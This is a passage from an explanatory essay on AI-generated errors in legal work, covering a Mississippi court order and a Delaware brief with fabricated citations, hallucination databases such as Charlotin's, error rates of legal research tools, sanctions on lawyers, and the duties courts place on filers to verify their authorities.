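On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. Grassley (2025) listed the order's errors in a letter. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the statute, made factual claims that the record did not support, and cited declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case. Insurance Journal (2025) adds that it referred to a case that does not exist. According to Magnolia Tribune, both sides noticed the errors, and within two days the state's lawyers asked for a correction.

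Wingate (2025) acknowledged that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. As in New Jersey, the court had published an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. Wingate replaced it on 23 July. He now has a second law clerk review every draft and has staff attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final version.

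Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain further. He later wrote that he meant a failure to check information, "rather than errors in core legal reasoning". This is only partly convincing, because declarations are evidence, and a conclusion that rests on evidence nobody gave is unsound even if every inference is valid. The order may have had enough other support, but a reader could not have known that without checking the order against the record.

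According to the judges, neither order was reviewed before it was issued, so the orders can't show whether a careful clerk would have missed the errors. They also reveal little about the models, because Neals did not give the version of ChatGPT or identify which errors came from it, and Wingate did not name the model that Perplexity was running.

The people who found the errors had the unusual advantage of already knowing the relevant facts, and they had lawyers with a reason to read closely. CorMedix knew what it had and had not said, and everyone in the Mississippi case knew who the parties were. The radiologists who received GPT-4's explanations had no opponent searching the text for mistakes.

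### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

In a 2026 Delaware case, people checked the filing, but the errors survived twice. The dispute was over whether the plaintiffs' opponents had to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees in advance. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January, and five days later the other side reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. The lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI, and filed a corrected version.

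Will (2026), the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the corrected brief had dropped quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to support the principle that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest, such as company directors) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle. The lawyer nevertheless insisted that the authorities he cited were real and supported his arguments.

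Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. A reviewer can catch a false quotation by searching the decision for its words, but has to read the decision to catch a false paraphrase.

According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise. He used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics.

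This is better evidence of a failed review than either federal order. The second failure is more telling because the other side had already pointed to the passages. It is hard to tell how much can be learned from the brief about the tool's reasoning, because the lawyer used AI to revise existing text. The tool may have invented the principle, or it may have garbled an accurate description while shortening it.

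### Three faults in citing authority

Lawyers call the statutes and decisions they rely on "authority". A legal argument can go wrong by citing authority that does not exist, by misstating authority that does, or by drawing a bad inference from authority it states correctly. The invented memo about the postman and the dog, which wrongly concluded that the owner was not liable for the bite, can illustrate all three:

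| Fault | How it would look in the memo | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The memo cites a ruling that no court ever made | Look up the citation |
| Misstated authority | The memo cites a real ruling about straying cattle as if it barred claims by anyone who reads a warning sign | Read the ruling |
| Bad inference | The memo states the statute correctly, then excuses the owner because the postman accepted the risk | Work through the argument with knowledge of the law and the facts |

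Software can catch most invented citations. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has a program that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. The program can confirm that a case exists, but finding out whether the case supports the argument requires reading it carefully.

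Even looking up a citation can miss a fake case if the database contains it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first high-profile American case of this kind, the judge attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, imported the full text of the fake decision and linked its citations, then removed it within days.

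A bad inference is the hardest error to detect because a reviewer has no document to compare it with. The postman memo would pass a citation check, and a reader who opened the statute would find that the memo describes it accurately. Lawyers also disagree in good faith about what follows from a decision, so a weak inference can look like ordinary advocacy.

Counts of AI errors in court will include a large share of the invented cases that come to light, fewer of the misstated ones, and almost none of the bad inferences. An invented case is a strong clue that the lawyer used AI, and a judge who finds one will often say so in the ruling. But judges were rejecting badly reasoned arguments long before language models, so they usually just reject a bad inference and have no reason to ask who or what wrote it.

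The recorded faults in the three incidents are nonexistent sources, false quotations, misstated decisions and wrong facts. These are all false premises, and none of the incidents clearly involves a bad inference. Controlled tests such as the Polish exam provide better evidence of weak legal reasoning.

### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known public list of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI had invented, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The list had 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

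Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases on the list in October, about two thirds, were American.

The list reflects where errors are easy to find as well as where people make them. Charlotin told Robert that he covers the United States especially well because its court records are easier to get. By UNC Law Library's count, about 720 of the 1,058 American cases listed in early June came from federal courts. Yet Hicks notes that people file the vast majority of American cases in state courts, whose records are more scattered. Professional publishers' totals also differ. Around early June, Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions that discussed suspect citations, and Westlaw to 797.

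Other lists have different criteria for inclusion. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

A case also gets onto the list only if someone notices the error, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin or one of his contacts finds that decision. In 2025 he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". In November 2026 he told Robert that there weren't that many cases, all things considered. Both statements could be true, since there could be several times as many undetected errors as listed ones, but still few compared with the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI. Nobody knows either number, so the list can't provide an error rate.

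The number of cases has recently been falling. Charlotin had recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

Delay may explain part of this, however. The list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older cases. Later additions will probably raise the recent totals too. Courts also take time to respond, and the Delaware judge issued her order about the lawyer's conduct more than five months after he filed the brief.

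Even a real decline in the count would mostly mean fewer invented citations. If newer tools cite real cases but misread some of them, the count could fall while the number of bad arguments stayed the same.

The list is even less useful for judging particular models. Charlotin includes a column for the AI tool, but some entries say only "Unidentified" or "Implied". ChatGPT appears in some of the best-known cases, including *Mata*, perhaps because so many people use it.

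### Error rates of legal research tools

Controlled tests can measure how often AI legal research tools hallucinate, which court records can't show. The best-known figures come from a 2025 study of leading commercial products by Magesh and colleagues. In these products, a model answers from retrieved legal documents, which should reduce invention. UNC Law Library reports that the study found hallucination rates of 17–33%.

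The chance of an error in a brief grows with each unchecked answer, as it does with each step of a long explanation. If a lawyer copies in five answers without checking them, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 61% at the lower error rate and 86% at the higher one.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because the products and their underlying models have changed. But it showed that an AI tool can have access to real documents and still describe them incorrectly.

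In 2026, Harvey, a legal AI company, tested AI-written briefs using real case law and federal court records. The briefs cited real cases, but according to Hicks's summary of the results, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

A citator, a database that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision, can catch reliance on an overturned ruling. To catch a needless concession or a missing argument, Hicks recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case. These two errors are failures of judgment, closer to weak reasoning than most of the errors that get lawyers into trouble. Hicks describes the kinds of mistakes the models made but not how often they made them, so there is no figure to compare with the earlier 17–33%.

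### Consequences for clients, lawyers and courts

A client can win despite a faulty brief. The Delaware court ruled for the plaintiffs on the fee dispute in February, long before it dealt with their lawyer's conduct. A brief with faulty reasoning can reach the right conclusion, and Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

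Lawyers' mistakes can also harm their clients. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which the court made both the defendants and their lawyers cover the costs that false citations had caused the plaintiff. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from continuing to represent the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

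Fines are often modest. In *Mata*, the court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Brinsa writes that the Delaware lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself, while his firm avoided a penalty because of its policy and training.

Lawyers risk much more if they mislead the court afterwards. The lawyers in *Mata* stood by the cases ChatGPT had invented and submitted copies of the opinions that it had also written, which contributed to the judge's finding of bad faith. Brinsa also describes a federal government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and didn't disclose that the quotations came from AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour and referred him for possible discipline.

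These errors take up courts' time and weaken some of their authority. A New York judge quoted by AFP warned that invented decisions can damage the reputations of the judges falsely named as having written them. Errors in a court's own orders are worse in one respect, because people have to obey them. Grassley contrasted Wingate's initial refusal to explain himself with another case in the same court, where a lawyer had to explain nonexistent citations under oath.

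### Duties to verify

The main duty comes from Delaware's Rule 11, which predates language models. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have a basis in existing law. Will held that an invented citation cannot meet this standard, and that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to a paralegal, "much less" to a program. The firm shares responsibility except in exceptional circumstances.

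Courts can hold several lawyers responsible for the same filing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five attorneys had violated its version of the rule by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority. It imposed no further sanctions on one and punished the other four according to their roles. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which a lawyer who received the brief at the last minute still breached the rules of professional conduct, though the judge did not fine him.

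Some courts now require more explicit checks. In 2025, the Delaware court ordered a man representing himself to certify any further use of generative AI, after he cited decisions that did not support his claims. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

The federal courts' interim guidance for their own staff, from July 2025, is looser. It allows experiments with AI and recommends that users consider disclosing their use of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

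These duties mostly address invented and misstated authority. Wingate's requirement to print every cited case would expose an invented case, since it could not be printed. It would expose a misstated one only if somebody read the pages, and the Delaware lawyer's correction shows that people may not do so even after a warning. Rule 11 could in principle also cover a bad inference, since a claim that does not follow from the law has no basis in it, but the sanctions here all concerned invented or misstated authorities. If a brief states the law correctly and then misapplies it, the opposing lawyer or the judge still has to notice the error.
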